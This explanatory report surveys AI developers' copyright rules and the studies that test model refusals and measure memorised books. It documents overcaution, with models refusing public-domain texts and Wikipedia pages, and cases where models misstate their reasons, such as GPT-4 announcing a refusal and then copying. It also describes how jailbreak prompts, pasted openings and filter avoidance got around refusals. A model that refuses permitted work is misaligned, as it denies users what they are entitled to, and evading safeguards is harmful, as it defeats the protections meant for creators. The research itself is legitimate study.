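Google says it designs its models to produce original content and not to replicate existing content at length. When an answer quotes a web page at length, the system can cite the page's address, and for code it may also give the license. Google can thus respond to a match by either stopping the answer or crediting the source.

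Google doesn't publish how long or how close a match must be to stop an answer. It advises developers who receive the recitation code to make the prompt more distinctive and raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. Both steps make the model less likely to repeat memorized text. They are of little use to someone who wants an exact copy of a public-domain poem, because the filter detects those exact words.

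Developers can adjust Gemini's filters for categories such as harassment, but Google documents no similar setting for recitation. It also doesn't seem to have published a rule on what Gemini should say to someone who asks for lyrics. Its general policy on generative AI forbids users to violate other people's intellectual property rights, but that rule applies to users, not to Gemini.

GitHub publishes more detail about Copilot's filter. If a user chooses to block matches, Copilot takes each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters or a few lines in total, and compares them with public code on GitHub. It doesn't show suggestions that match or nearly match. If the user allows matches, Copilot can show where the code appears and which license applies.

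GitHub says that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions typically match public code. The optional filter that blocks these matches searches an index of public GitHub repositories, which GitHub refreshes every few months, so it can miss newly published code and code hosted elsewhere. GitHub introduced the filter in June 2022, about five months before programmers sued over Copilot in *Doe v. GitHub*. The suit therefore can't have caused it, although programmers had been complaining about copied code since 2021.

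The individual user, or the organization that pays for Copilot, makes the choice. This safeguard gives users more control than any other described here. For a business, the choice can also affect whether Microsoft's indemnity applies.

### What Meta and xAI publish

Neither Meta nor xAI seems to have published a specific rule on whether its models should supply lyrics, poems or passages from books.

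Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids users to infringe other people's rights, including through the outputs of products built on Llama. Unusually, the license also ends a company's right to use Llama if the company sues Meta or anyone else claiming that the model or its outputs infringe the company's intellectual property. This deters some lawsuits against Meta and other users of Llama, but it doesn't limit what the model will recite.

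The public knows about the "mitigations" in Llama's training mainly because authors sued Meta. The court record in *Kadrey v. Meta* contains more about how Llama handles copied text than Meta's published rules do. This may be because other people can modify Llama, so a published rule would describe only how it behaves at release.

xAI has posted system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, on GitHub since May 2025, and its acceptable use policy forbids users to violate copyright. As with Meta's policy, this makes the user responsible for avoiding infringement and gives no indication of when the model should refuse.

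xAI and Meta also made fewer promises to European regulators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, including the copyright chapter. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The AI Act still applies to both companies, but they have not made the code's promise to prevent copied output.

### The rules compared

Developers differ most in who can change a rule. A Copilot user can turn the filter off in the settings, while even OpenAI can't suspend its Root rule with a message to the model. The rules also vary in precision, from a sentence about respecting creators to exact limits on words or dates. Researchers who test refusals need to know which kind of rule they are testing, because precise rules are easier to check.

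| Document | Scope | Exceptions | Layer | Who can override it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Creators' intellectual property rights; examples are lyrics and a paywalled article | Summaries and short excerpts of lyrics | Training | Nobody by message; OpenAI can revise the document | None specific; general goals include avoiding legal harm |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Helping to infringe creators' rights | Analysis, brief quotation, parody | Training | Only Anthropic can revise it | Care for creators' rights |
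| Claude's search instructions, 2025 (leaked) | Quotations of 15 words or more, more than one quotation per answer, any lyrics, summaries that replace the source | One shorter quotation, except from lyrics | System prompt | Anthropic | Respect for copyright |
| Claude Fable 5.1 prompt, September 2026 | Lyrics, poems, and passages from books and articles, even in part | Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 | System prompt | Anthropic; the prompt doesn't apply to the API | None for text |
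| Claude Opus 5 prompt, November 2026 | No rule on lyrics or passages in its refusal section | – | An "ip_reminder" may add instructions | Anthropic | – |
| Google's Gemini API documentation | Output that closely resembles existing text; no published threshold | Some long quotations appear with a citation | Output filter | No documented setting for developers | Models should produce original content |
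| GitHub Copilot's documentation | Matches with public code over about 150 characters | Matches appear with license details if the user allows them | Output filter | The user or their organization | Lets users decide whether to use matching code |
| Meta's Llama policy and license | Infringement by users; no public rule found on what the model should refuse | – | Terms of use | Meta sets the terms | Other people's rights |
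| xAI's policy and Grok prompts | Copyright violations by users; no public rule found on lyrics or passages | – | Terms of use | xAI sets the terms | Compliance with the law |

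## Tests of when models refuse and when they copy

Researchers have tested how models follow rules like these by asking for copyrighted text and recording the answers. The main difficulty is that a low copying score can mean either that the model refused or that it doesn't remember the text, and only a refusal is evidence of a safeguard.

Suppose Model A and Model B look equally careful because each copies 2 of 100 protected texts. When researchers ask for 100 public-domain texts, which anyone may copy, Model A copies 60 and Model B copies 3. If Model A remembered the protected texts equally well and treated them the same way, it would have copied about 60 of those too. Model B recites almost nothing from either set, and the difference between 2 and 3 could easily be chance. The ratio of protected copies to public-domain copies is about 0.03 for Model A, the more selective model, and 0.67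 for Model B.

This comparison can still be misleading. Old books appear on many websites, so a model may have memorized them better than recent ones, which would lower the ratio even without a safeguard. Model B might also be refusing every request for a long passage, whether the book is old or recent. Researchers therefore have to read the answers as well as count the copied words.

### Protected books and public-domain books

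*LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models in this way, using the versions available in January 2024. The researchers chose 20 popular books still under European copyright and 20 by authors who died before 1954, whose copyright has expired there. Their prompts asked for text such as a full first chapter or the passage that introduces a character. A few used simple tricks, such as telling the model to pretend the year was 2090.

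Mueller and colleagues counted a copied passage only if it was longer than 160 characters, or roughly 27 words. The figure comes from a German law on platforms that host users' uploads. Under certain conditions, the law presumes that an upload with up to 160 characters of someone else's text is lawful. For their experiment, the researchers presumed that anything longer was an infringement.

Under the German law, a longer quotation loses the presumption but may still be lawful. A shorter one may infringe, because European copyright law has no general exemption for short copies. The law also applies to uploads, not chatbots. The threshold is therefore useful as a consistent cutoff for research, but it doesn't determine whether a particular answer was legal. It is much stricter than the 200-word limit in HarperCollins's license and looser than the 15-word limit in Claude's leaked search instructions.

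The matching method also affected the count. Mueller and colleagues allowed isolated one-word differences, such as those between British and American editions, and found 52.5% more matches than with an exact comparison. An output filter that checks only for exact matches would presumably miss many of those additional matches.

GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 chat model copied similar amounts of protected text, 775 and 697 characters per book, respectively. But GPT-4 copied about 33,000 characters per public-domain book, while Llama 2 copied only about 1,900. GPT-4 was therefore far more selective, with a ratio of protected to public-domain text of 0.023, compared with 0.367 for Llama 2.

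GPT-3.5 had the same ratio as GPT-4 but refused far more requests, including most of those for public-domain books. In a sample of answers that the researchers labeled by hand, GPT-4 refused 74% of requests for protected books and 19% of requests for public-domain books, while GPT-3.5 refused 96% and 91%. Its good ratio came from the few passages it did copy. Alpaca, a much smaller model, had a ratio of 0.022 and refused nothing in the sample. It probably remembered only scraps of the most popular old books.

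When refusing, GPT-4 sometimes gave the correct publication date of a public-domain book but still claimed that the book was under copyright. In about 3% of its answers in a smaller sample, it announced a refusal but then copied more than 160 characters.

Mueller and colleagues also tested older versions of OpenAI's models, which helps date the company's safeguards. Between the versions of June 13 and November 6, 2023, GPT-4's copying from protected books fell from 3,324 characters per book to 775, while its copying from public-domain books rose by about 40%. GPT-3.5's copying from protected books fell from 2,895 characters to 62, but its copying from public-domain books also fell, by about 90%. Mueller and colleagues suspect that only large models can tell protected books from public-domain ones.

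The New York Times sued seven weeks after the November version, so its suit can't explain either change. The timing supports OpenAI's statement in January 2024 that its recent models had already made progress. But authors had sued OpenAI over books earlier in 2023, and those suits could have contributed.

The June versions often began to recite a protected book and stopped abruptly after a few words, which suggests an output filter. Peter Henderson and colleagues had reported similar behavior in 2023. OpenAI may therefore have been filtering some output before the Times sued, although the filter at issue in that case could be a later one.

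### Changing the prompt

In many tests, researchers ask for a text by its title, which is the easiest kind of request for a model to recognize. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, also gave eight models the first 50 words of a work with no instruction. The protected texts were 50 bestselling books and the lyrics of the 100 most-streamed songs on Spotify, which they compared with 100 books and 100 poems in the public domain.

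GPT-4o refused 98% of direct requests for the opening of a protected book and every direct request for lyrics. When the prompt supplied the first 50 words instead, the model refused none of the book requests and 17% of the song requests. It usually continued the books in its own words. The longest run of copied words averaged fewer than nine, though one reached 119. OpenAI had accused the Times of getting copied articles by pasting in long excerpts. These results confirm that such prompts get around refusals, but they also show that the prompts seldom produce long copies.

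GPT-3.5 refused 95% of direct requests for lyrics but only 18% of those for protected books. Authors had sued OpenAI, whereas the American music publishers had sued Anthropic. If OpenAI had made its models refuse only the texts it had been sued over, GPT-3.5 should have refused requests for books more often than requests for lyrics. It may be easier to train a model to refuse requests for lyrics, because people ask for them in predictable words and usually want the whole work.

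Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024, was the most restrictive. It refused all direct requests for protected books and lyrics. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, it refused 75% of protected books and 75% of public-domain books, so it showed no sign of distinguishing them. It refused 81% of the old poems. It once declined to give the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, on the grounds that this would copy "copyrighted material".

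The music publishers complained in October 2023 that Claude supplied lyrics in most cases. By mid-2024, when *SHIELD* appeared, a Claude model was refusing every direct request for a popular song. This fits the other evidence that Anthropic strengthened its safeguards between those dates. It also suggests that part of the improvement came from broader refusals, which also turned away users who wanted old poems.

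Liu and colleagues then combined the direct requests with 76 existing jailbreak prompts. Most failed, with Claude still refusing 98% of requests for lyrics and GPT-4o refusing 92%. But at least one prompt got 129 consecutive words of lyrics from Claude, and another got 314 words from GPT-3.5. The average refusal rate understates this weakness, because a person needs only one prompt that works and can share it with others.

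The 129 words that Claude copied are also relevant to BMG's lawsuit. Anthropic has argued that BMG's complaint contains no copied output from any Claude model released after October 2023. Liu and colleagues got copied output from a 2024 Claude model, although BMG may not own the song and a court might give little weight to output obtained with a jailbreak.

### Text the user supplies

When a user pastes a text into the prompt, the model doesn't need to remember it, so a failure to copy is easier to interpret, but whether the model should refuse is harder to judge. In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked six models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate passages supplied in the prompt. The passages came from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation, and some carried copyright notices.

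GPT-4 Turbo refused 53% of requests to repeat a passage, while the other five models refused between 0% and 22%. Only GPT-4 Turbo responded much to the notices. When the researchers' prompt told it not to follow instructions involving copyrighted content, it copied less but didn't stop, even when they repeated the warning ten times.

Low copying didn't always mean that a model had refused. When told to repeat a passage, one model instead guessed which novel it came from and asked whether the guess was right. Xu and colleagues call this "false compliance" because the model seems to respect copyright but has only misunderstood the request.

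In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 12 models that can read text in images, using 50,000 pairs of requests and protected passages. Without a copyright notice, GPT-4o refused 91% of requests to repeat a passage, Claude 3.7 refused 22% and Gemini 2.0 refused 0.09%. Although Gemini refused less often than Claude, its answers overlapped less with the originals, at 49% against 75%. A full copyright notice in the text of the prompt raised Claude's average refusal rate across the test's four tasks from 7% to 28%, but Gemini's only from 0.6% to 3.6%.

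GPT-4o refused 95% of requests for translations but only 8% of requests for paraphrases. Copyright law does little to explain the gap, because an unauthorized translation and a close paraphrase can both infringe.

Both teams counted these refusals as successes, and the 2025 paper supports this by citing OpenAI's rule on respecting creators. But OpenAI's Model Spec makes an exception for text that the user supplies, so GPT-4o failed by the company's own standard when it refused those translations. The researchers have a better case when a chatbot finds the text through a web search, because the user may not already have had a copy.

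Over-refusal is easier to see when the supplied text has an open license. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages, which anyone may copy with attribution. GPT models sometimes declined on copyright grounds. In one answer, the model said it couldn't repeat the text "due to its length and copyright policies".

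In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. These figures include refusals for any reason, and the paper does not count copyright refusals separately. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned length, so copyright alone can account for only a small share. The GPT-5 figure excludes answers that agreed to repeat a page but broke off partway, which also left the user without the full page.

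Dai and colleagues don't assume that the reasons a model gives are the real ones. GPT-4.1 gave length as its reason for refusing one page but repeated more than 380 longer pages. A model's explanation could also be wrong when it mentions copyright, so a count of such refusals may include some with other causes. Answers also varied between attempts. GPT-4.1 refused the page on abortion outright in 88 of 100 attempts, so testing each text once gives only a rough measure.

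### Alternatives to refusing

A safeguard that blocks copying without refusing can leave the user with a false quotation. Liu and colleagues tested MemFree decoding, a filter for exact matches, by asking Llama 3 for the first 100 words of the first Harry Potter book. With MemFree, the output was labeled as the first 100 words but described Mr. Dursley as bald and included invented complaints about the neighbors. A user could easily mistake this for the real text. It may also still infringe copyright, because a copy doesn't have to be exact to infringe.

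Liu and colleagues' safeguard makes the model refuse instead. It detects protected text, looks up the work's copyright status on the web and shows the model examples of how to respond. With the safeguard, GPT-4o's refusal rate for protected books rose from 49% to 100%, and the smaller Llama 3 model's rose from 5% to 95%. In a separate check, the safeguard didn't cause further refusals of public-domain text. Because it looks up each work, it could also adjust as copyrights expire, unlike a cutoff year in a system prompt.

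Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won’t*, tried to replace flat refusals with more useful answers. They built their system, FUA-LLM, in three steps:

1. They trained a small open model on 252 American fair use cases.
2. With the help of intellectual property lawyers, they collected 9,000 risky requests, each with a better and a worse answer. The better answers might summarize a work or point to a lawful source.
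3. They trained the model to prefer the better answers.

When a user sends a request, a separate program checks whether it seems to involve a protected work and searches the web to confirm this. The request goes to the specially trained model only after the search confirms it.

The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 on a measure that is high only if an answer is both helpful and unlikely to infringe. On Llama 3.1, FUA-LLM scored 0.76, Liu and colleagues' safeguard scored 0.21 and the unmodified model scored 0.04. FUA-LLM copied slightly more than the refusing safeguard. Its longest copied run averaged 3.3 words, compared with 2.1 for the safeguard, but both were very short. Copyright experts rated FUA-LLM's answers about 8 out of 10 on average, and gave the lowest marks to its answers to requests for verbatim excerpts.

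This is encouraging, but Sen Sharma and colleagues designed the measure themselves, and any measure that rewards helpfulness will penalize a safeguard built to refuse. Their test requests also came from the same nine categories they had used in training. At least one published score, a utility of 5.26, looks like a misprint, since the others are below 1.

FUA-LLM can also be more cautious than its name suggests. In one example, a user wants the first 100 words of the Harry Potter book to study for school. The model declines to quote them and offers guidance on studying the book. The guidance makes the refusal more helpful, but quoting 100 words for private study might well be fair use. The nine categories also include fan fiction and alternative endings, so the training may make a model more cautious about requests that a simple rule against reciting lyrics wouldn't cover.

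### Comparing safeguards on the same model

*CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, September 2026) removed the uncertainty about what models had memorized by training a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on five public-domain novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, until the models could recite long passages. It then treated the novels as if they were under copyright and compared three safeguards. Each was meant to stop the model from continuing a passage or retelling an episode, while still letting it answer factual questions about the book.

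One safeguard uses a second model, trained on the novels, to identify words likely to come from them, and makes those words less probable as the main model writes. With this safeguard, the Llama model still copied about 20% of each following passage on average, down from 26%, and its answers remained readable.

Training the model to prefer refusals reduced copying to 0.2%, but 58% of its answers to factual questions then broke down into repetitive loops. The same problem affected only 10% to 14% of the Mistral model's answers.

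The remaining safeguard checks the model's internal activity before it answers and substitutes a fixed refusal if the request looks risky. It reduced copying to 3% but blocked 84% of requests to describe an episode. Alshehyari and colleagues wanted to stop retellings that follow the book too closely, so they count those blocks as successes. But one of their requests was to describe Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Dracula. A short answer would be an ordinary summary, which OpenAI's published rule permits.

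The researchers deliberately made small models memorize text, so the percentages don't predict how a commercial chatbot would behave. But the comparison does show that a model can score very low on copying even when its other answers have become much worse.

### Over-refusal and under-refusal figures

The tests used different texts, prompts and definitions, so the figures can only be used to compare models within the same test. In the last column, a model that didn't refuse a request didn't necessarily copy anything. The table counts refusals to translate pasted text as over-refusals, in line with OpenAI's published rule.

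| Test | Model | Over-refusal | Under-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | GPT-4 | Refused 19% of requests for public-domain books | Copied over 160 characters in 7.3% of answers about protected books |
| Mueller and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 91% | 1.2% |
| Mueller and colleagues | Llama 2 (70B) | 12% | 8.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | Refused 75% of public-domain books and 81% of poems | Didn't refuse 25% of protected books and 13% of lyrics |
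| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2% of books, 1.5% of poems | 51% of books, 41.5% of lyrics |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% of books, 14.5% of poems | 100% of books, 97.5% of lyrics |
| Xu and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | Refused 19% of translations of supplied text | Not applicable |
| Xu and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o | Refused 95% of translations of text in images | Not applicable |
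| Dai and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Refused 3.9% of Wikipedia pages, for any reason | Not applicable |
| Dai and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1.2%, for any reason | Not applicable |
| Alshehyari and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B) with the internal check | Blocked 84% of requests to describe an episode | Copied more than half of the passage in 2.5% of attempts |

Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more requests for public-domain text than for protected text, so its refusals can't have depended much on copyright status.

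### Which safeguard refused

Tests of commercial chatbots usually don't show which safeguard produced an answer. A polite refusal could come from training or a system prompt, and an abrupt stop suggests an output filter but doesn't prove there is one. The tests are therefore limited evidence of a developer's choices. For example, OpenAI might have reduced GPT-4's copying in 2023 by retraining the model, filtering its output, or both.

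When a model's weights are public, researchers can also study its internal activity. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal activity of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with that of a DeepSeek model. Their method finds patterns that occur in only one of the two models, and researchers don't have to specify in advance what to look for. One pattern in the OpenAI model controlled copyright refusals. They could stop the model from reproducing protected material by strengthening this pattern, or get it to reproduce the material by weakening it.

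This is direct evidence that OpenAI trained a copyright refusal into the weights of at least one model, with no filter or system prompt involved. It would be useful to test whether weakening the pattern also makes the model recite public-domain poems that it wrongly refuses. If it does, the same mechanism would cause these wrong refusals and protect copyrighted text, and a developer would find it hard to reduce one without reducing the other.

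The commercial models in these tests are no newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Earlier results are a poor guide to later models, since GPT-3.5's copying of protected books fell by 98% in less than five months. Tests run through an API can also miss safeguards such as Anthropic's September 2026 rule on lyrics and poems, which covers only Claude's website and apps.

Researchers could test whether the app's system prompt affects which poems Claude Fable 5.1 refuses to reproduce. They could ask for well-known poems from 1928 and 1929, both in the app and through the API. If the model refused only the 1929 poems in the app but treated both years alike through the API, the system prompt would be the likely cause.

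## Studies that measure memorized text

A chatbot's refusal to recite a song doesn't show whether it has memorized the lyrics. Tests of refusals can estimate memorization only indirectly, for example by comparing protected books with public-domain ones. Some researchers measure memorized text directly. Their results are clearest for models with downloadable weights, because they can read the probability that the model assigns to each token.

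### The chance of an exact copy

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues measured p, the chance that a language model given the first 50 tokens of a book passage would produce the next 50 exactly. They fed the real passage to the model, recorded the probability it assigned to each of the last 50 tokens, and multiplied those probabilities. Because the model doesn't have to write anything, this method can measure chances far too small to find by repeatedly generating text.

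A second attempt can succeed where the first one failed. If every attempt has the same chance p, each fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one exact copy is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.01, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 0.37, so at least one attempt succeeds about 63% of the time.

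| Chance per attempt (p) | At least one copy in 10 attempts | At least one copy in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Nearly certain | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly certain | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | About 300 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The attempts can come from different people. If 300 people each gave a model the same opening and p were 1%, at least one of them would probably receive the exact continuation. But few people type the first 50 tokens of a passage, so p isn't the chance that an ordinary request produces a copy.

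Fifty tokens is about 37 words, so a 300-word page is roughly eight such passages in a row. If the model had a 1% chance of reproducing each passage correctly, it would produce the whole page once in 10 quadrillion attempts. With a 90% chance per passage, it would succeed 43% of the time. Long exact copies therefore come only from text that the model has memorized very well.

### Which books the models had memorized

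Cooper and colleagues applied this method to a non-random sample of 50 books from the pirated Books3 collection, including bestsellers, academic works and books by the writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey*. They tested models that simply continue a text and haven't had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so refusals could not prevent the models from producing memorized text.

The researchers started a new passage every ten characters in each book, which gave them about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The table shows how much of two books each model would continue exactly, at three minimum values of p. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

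| Model | Book | p at least 50% | p at least 10% | p at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 (65B) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Llama 1 (65B) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia (12B) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
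| Pythia (12B) | *Sandman Slim* | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 had memorized nearly all of the Harry Potter book and almost none of Kadrey's novel. Llama 1 is nearly the same size but had memorized much less, so the developer's choices also mattered. Pythia, a smaller model, had memorized almost nothing of either book, even though its training data included Books3. A book's presence in the training data is therefore poor evidence that a particular model has memorized it.

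Most of the 50 books looked like *Sandman Slim*, whichever model the researchers tested. The main exceptions were very famous books, such as *1984*. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and one of the paper's authors, had expected the models to reproduce 1% or 2% of a book and was surprised by the variation, according to Understanding AI's *Meta’s Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* (2025). (The 42% corresponds to the 43.26% in the table.)

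These percentages combine many separate passages, each of which the model continued from the book's real text, so they don't show that it could write out the whole book unaided. To test that, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 only the first line of the first chapter and had it continue from its own output. It produced nearly the entire Harry Potter book, and most of the differences were in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

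The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that the same technique produced more than 10,000 words of Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay "The Case for Reparations", about two-thirds of it. Coates is one of the writers who sued Meta, and his book *We Were Eight Years in Power* reprints the essay. Cooper and colleagues found that the models had barely memorized most of the plaintiffs' works, but they name that book as an exception.

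This weakens one of the findings in *Kadrey*. Judge Chhabria relied on testimony that Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, and *The Atlantic* considers that testimony disproved. The expert may have tested other versions of Llama, so both results could be right. But to find out whether a model can reproduce a particular book, a court evidently needs a test of that model on that book.

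### How long a match has to be

A model can reproduce a few words of a book without having memorized them, because ordinary English is fairly predictable. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens as the usual minimum for claiming memorization.

Researchers can check a threshold by running the same test on text that the model can't have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the openings of Wikipedia passages and compared its next ten tokens with the originals. The model matched 7.5% of the passages from its training data, but also 1.8% of comparable passages that weren't in the data. About a quarter of the apparent memorization at that length was therefore good guessing.

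The choice of threshold matters in court because plaintiffs cite these studies. Cooper writes that current and prospective plaintiffs had asked about a paper reporting that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That figure counted matches as short as five words, and Cooper considers it invalid. Cooper doesn't dispute the paper's longest copied passages, which were hundreds of words long.

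Tests that count only exact copies underestimate memorization, because they miss copies that differ by even one word. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), an early Llama model had a 14% chance of reproducing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Also counting two slightly different versions raised the chance to 36%. One of those versions was more likely than the exact text.

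### Whether the model is itself a copy

Cooper and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a legal analysis of its results that partly supports each side. The main point for copyright owners is that a model that has memorized most of a book may itself be an infringing copy of the book, or a derivative work. Fair use could still excuse that copy, as it could excuse the copies made for training. But the defense may be harder to make for a company that sells or gives away the model, because the weights it distributes contain the memorized text.

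The paper conservatively estimates that people had downloaded Llama 3.1 (70B) a million times, and each download could count as distributing a copy of the Harry Potter book. It also calculates that if a court found 3% of the books in Books3 copied in a model, damages of $150,000 per book would total nearly $1 billion. The paper stresses that it does not measure whether 3% is realistic. A court could also order the destruction of infringing copies, which here would mean destroying the model.

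Models memorize much more of some books than others, which helps developers defend against class actions. The copyright owners must show that their claims have enough in common, which is hard if a model has memorized one plaintiff's book and not another's. The class settlement with Anthropic covered books that the company had downloaded, so nobody had to work out which of them Claude had memorized.

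The paper is also cautious about outputs, because a user would need hundreds or thousands of attempts to get 50 tokens of most of the memorized text it found. A user who makes that many attempts seems more responsible for the copy than the developer, and there are easier ways to pirate a book. This reasoning works poorly for *1984*, where a handful of attempts can yield a lot of text, and worse for Harry Potter. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta, in copyright cases, but some of the paper's conclusions are very unwelcome to such companies.

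*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that extracting protected text from a model does not by itself establish that the model holds a copy, because the user plays a central part in producing the text. This is a good argument about who is responsible for the output, but it is less convincing about the weights, because a user who types one line of a novel and receives the rest did not supply the remaining text.

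Classifying a model that yields a book only with some probability is harder. Lemley told The Atlantic that he isn't sure whether a model "contains" a copy or has instructions for creating one on request. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) examines whether copyright law should treat such a model as a fixed copy. The Munich court has already done so for the nine songs in its case. The question is still open in the United States, and careful measurement of p can't settle it because the statute doesn't specify how probable a copy has to be.

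### News articles in 2024

Researchers can't run the same calculation on most commercial chatbots because the companies don't reveal the necessary probabilities. Researchers have to ask for text and examine what the chatbot returns, so the model's safeguards affect the measurement.

An early study, *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe and colleagues, 2024), tested models on 99 of the articles that The New York Times listed in Exhibit J of its complaint, 100 other Times articles from 2022 or earlier, and 90 articles published after the models' training had ended. In the first test, GPT-4's longest run of copied text averaged 65 characters, or roughly a dozen words, for the articles in the lawsuit, compared with 33 characters for the other old articles and 29 for the new ones, which the model can't have memorized.

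Freeman and colleagues conclude that text repeated often in the training data is easier to recover. They inferred the repetition from how widely the articles in the lawsuit had been republished, and didn't count copies in OpenAI's data. The inference fits the controlled experiments on repetition and OpenAI's objection that the Times had picked old articles that had spread across the web. The researchers also failed to reproduce the copied passages of about 2,000 characters that the Times had reported, perhaps because OpenAI had changed its models.

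The averages leave out every answer that the model refused or a filter blocked. GPT-4's safeguards stopped 53% of the answers about lawsuit articles in that test, but only 3% of those about other old articles and 1% of those about new ones. The corresponding figures for Anthropic's Opus model were 73%, 83% and 66%. Opus seems to have reacted to the kind of request, while OpenAI's safeguards reacted to particular texts. The average for GPT-4 is probably too low, because the safeguards blocked answers about the articles it was most likely to copy.

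Freeman and colleagues attribute OpenAI's filtering to the litigation. The timing fits, since they ran their tests at least six months after the Times sued, and OpenAI could have added the articles in Exhibit J to its filter. But the Times presumably chose articles that GPT-4 recited well, so a filter built from the texts that OpenAI's models recite most would include many of them anyway. The filter also blocked parts of a documentary unrelated to the exhibit and let at least one Times article through. In 2026, OpenAI's witness couldn't determine whether the Project Giraffe filter included Times articles. If that is the filter Freeman and colleagues encountered, it probably included some by 2024.

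### A Harry Potter book from commercial chatbots

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained much longer copies in a later study, *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model a short piece from the beginning of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more.

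To measure the result, they calculated what they call near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that the output reproduces in order and nearly word for word:

1. They find every run of words that the book and the output share.
2. They join runs separated by no more than two words, and discard anything still shorter than 20 words.
3. They join what remains across gaps of up to ten words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
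4. They add up the matching words and divide by the length of the book.

If the surviving blocks of a 100,000-word novel contain 40,000 matching words, its near-verbatim recall is 40%. The 100-word minimum makes a coincidental match very unlikely, but the measure misses shorter copies and passages that the model produces out of order.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* without a jailbreak. Gemini's near-verbatim recall was 76.8%, or roughly 60,000 words, and Grok's was 70.3%. Gemini's longest block was 9,070 words, and Grok's was 6,337. By comparison, HarperCollins's license allows 200 consecutive words.

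In early runs, a Google safeguard sometimes stopped Gemini and returned a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and the researchers adjusted their approach to avoid this. Grok refused only once in the main tests. It recited *1984* until the 24th request for more, then offered to continue the story in a way that "respects the source material".

These are the best results from single runs with settings tuned for each model, so they don't show that Gemini has memorized more than Grok. Ahmed and colleagues tested 13 older books, chosen mostly because Llama 3.1 had memorized them well, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced came to about 3,700 words. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the models' training data ended, and none of the four models could continue it.

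The successful Gemini run cost $2.44, less than most paperbacks, although that excludes the earlier runs needed to find the right settings. Nearly a quarter of the book's text was missing or altered, which makes the output a poor substitute for the original, but it is still strong evidence that the model's weights contain the book.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 declined the same opening request. Their developers had made the more explicit commitments to withhold protected text, and both were defending lawsuits over text their chatbots had copied. Four models are too few to show that the lawsuits or the commitments caused the refusals, but the pattern is what one would expect if they had.

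### How the developers responded

Ahmed and colleagues told all four companies about the results on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's interface, but companies routinely retire old models. When the 90 days ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

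The companies have said little in public. None of those mentioned in The Atlantic's article agreed to an interview. In 2023, OpenAI told the Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". That statement is hard to reconcile with the later results for GPT-4.1, whose longest near-verbatim block from the Harry Potter book was 821 words.

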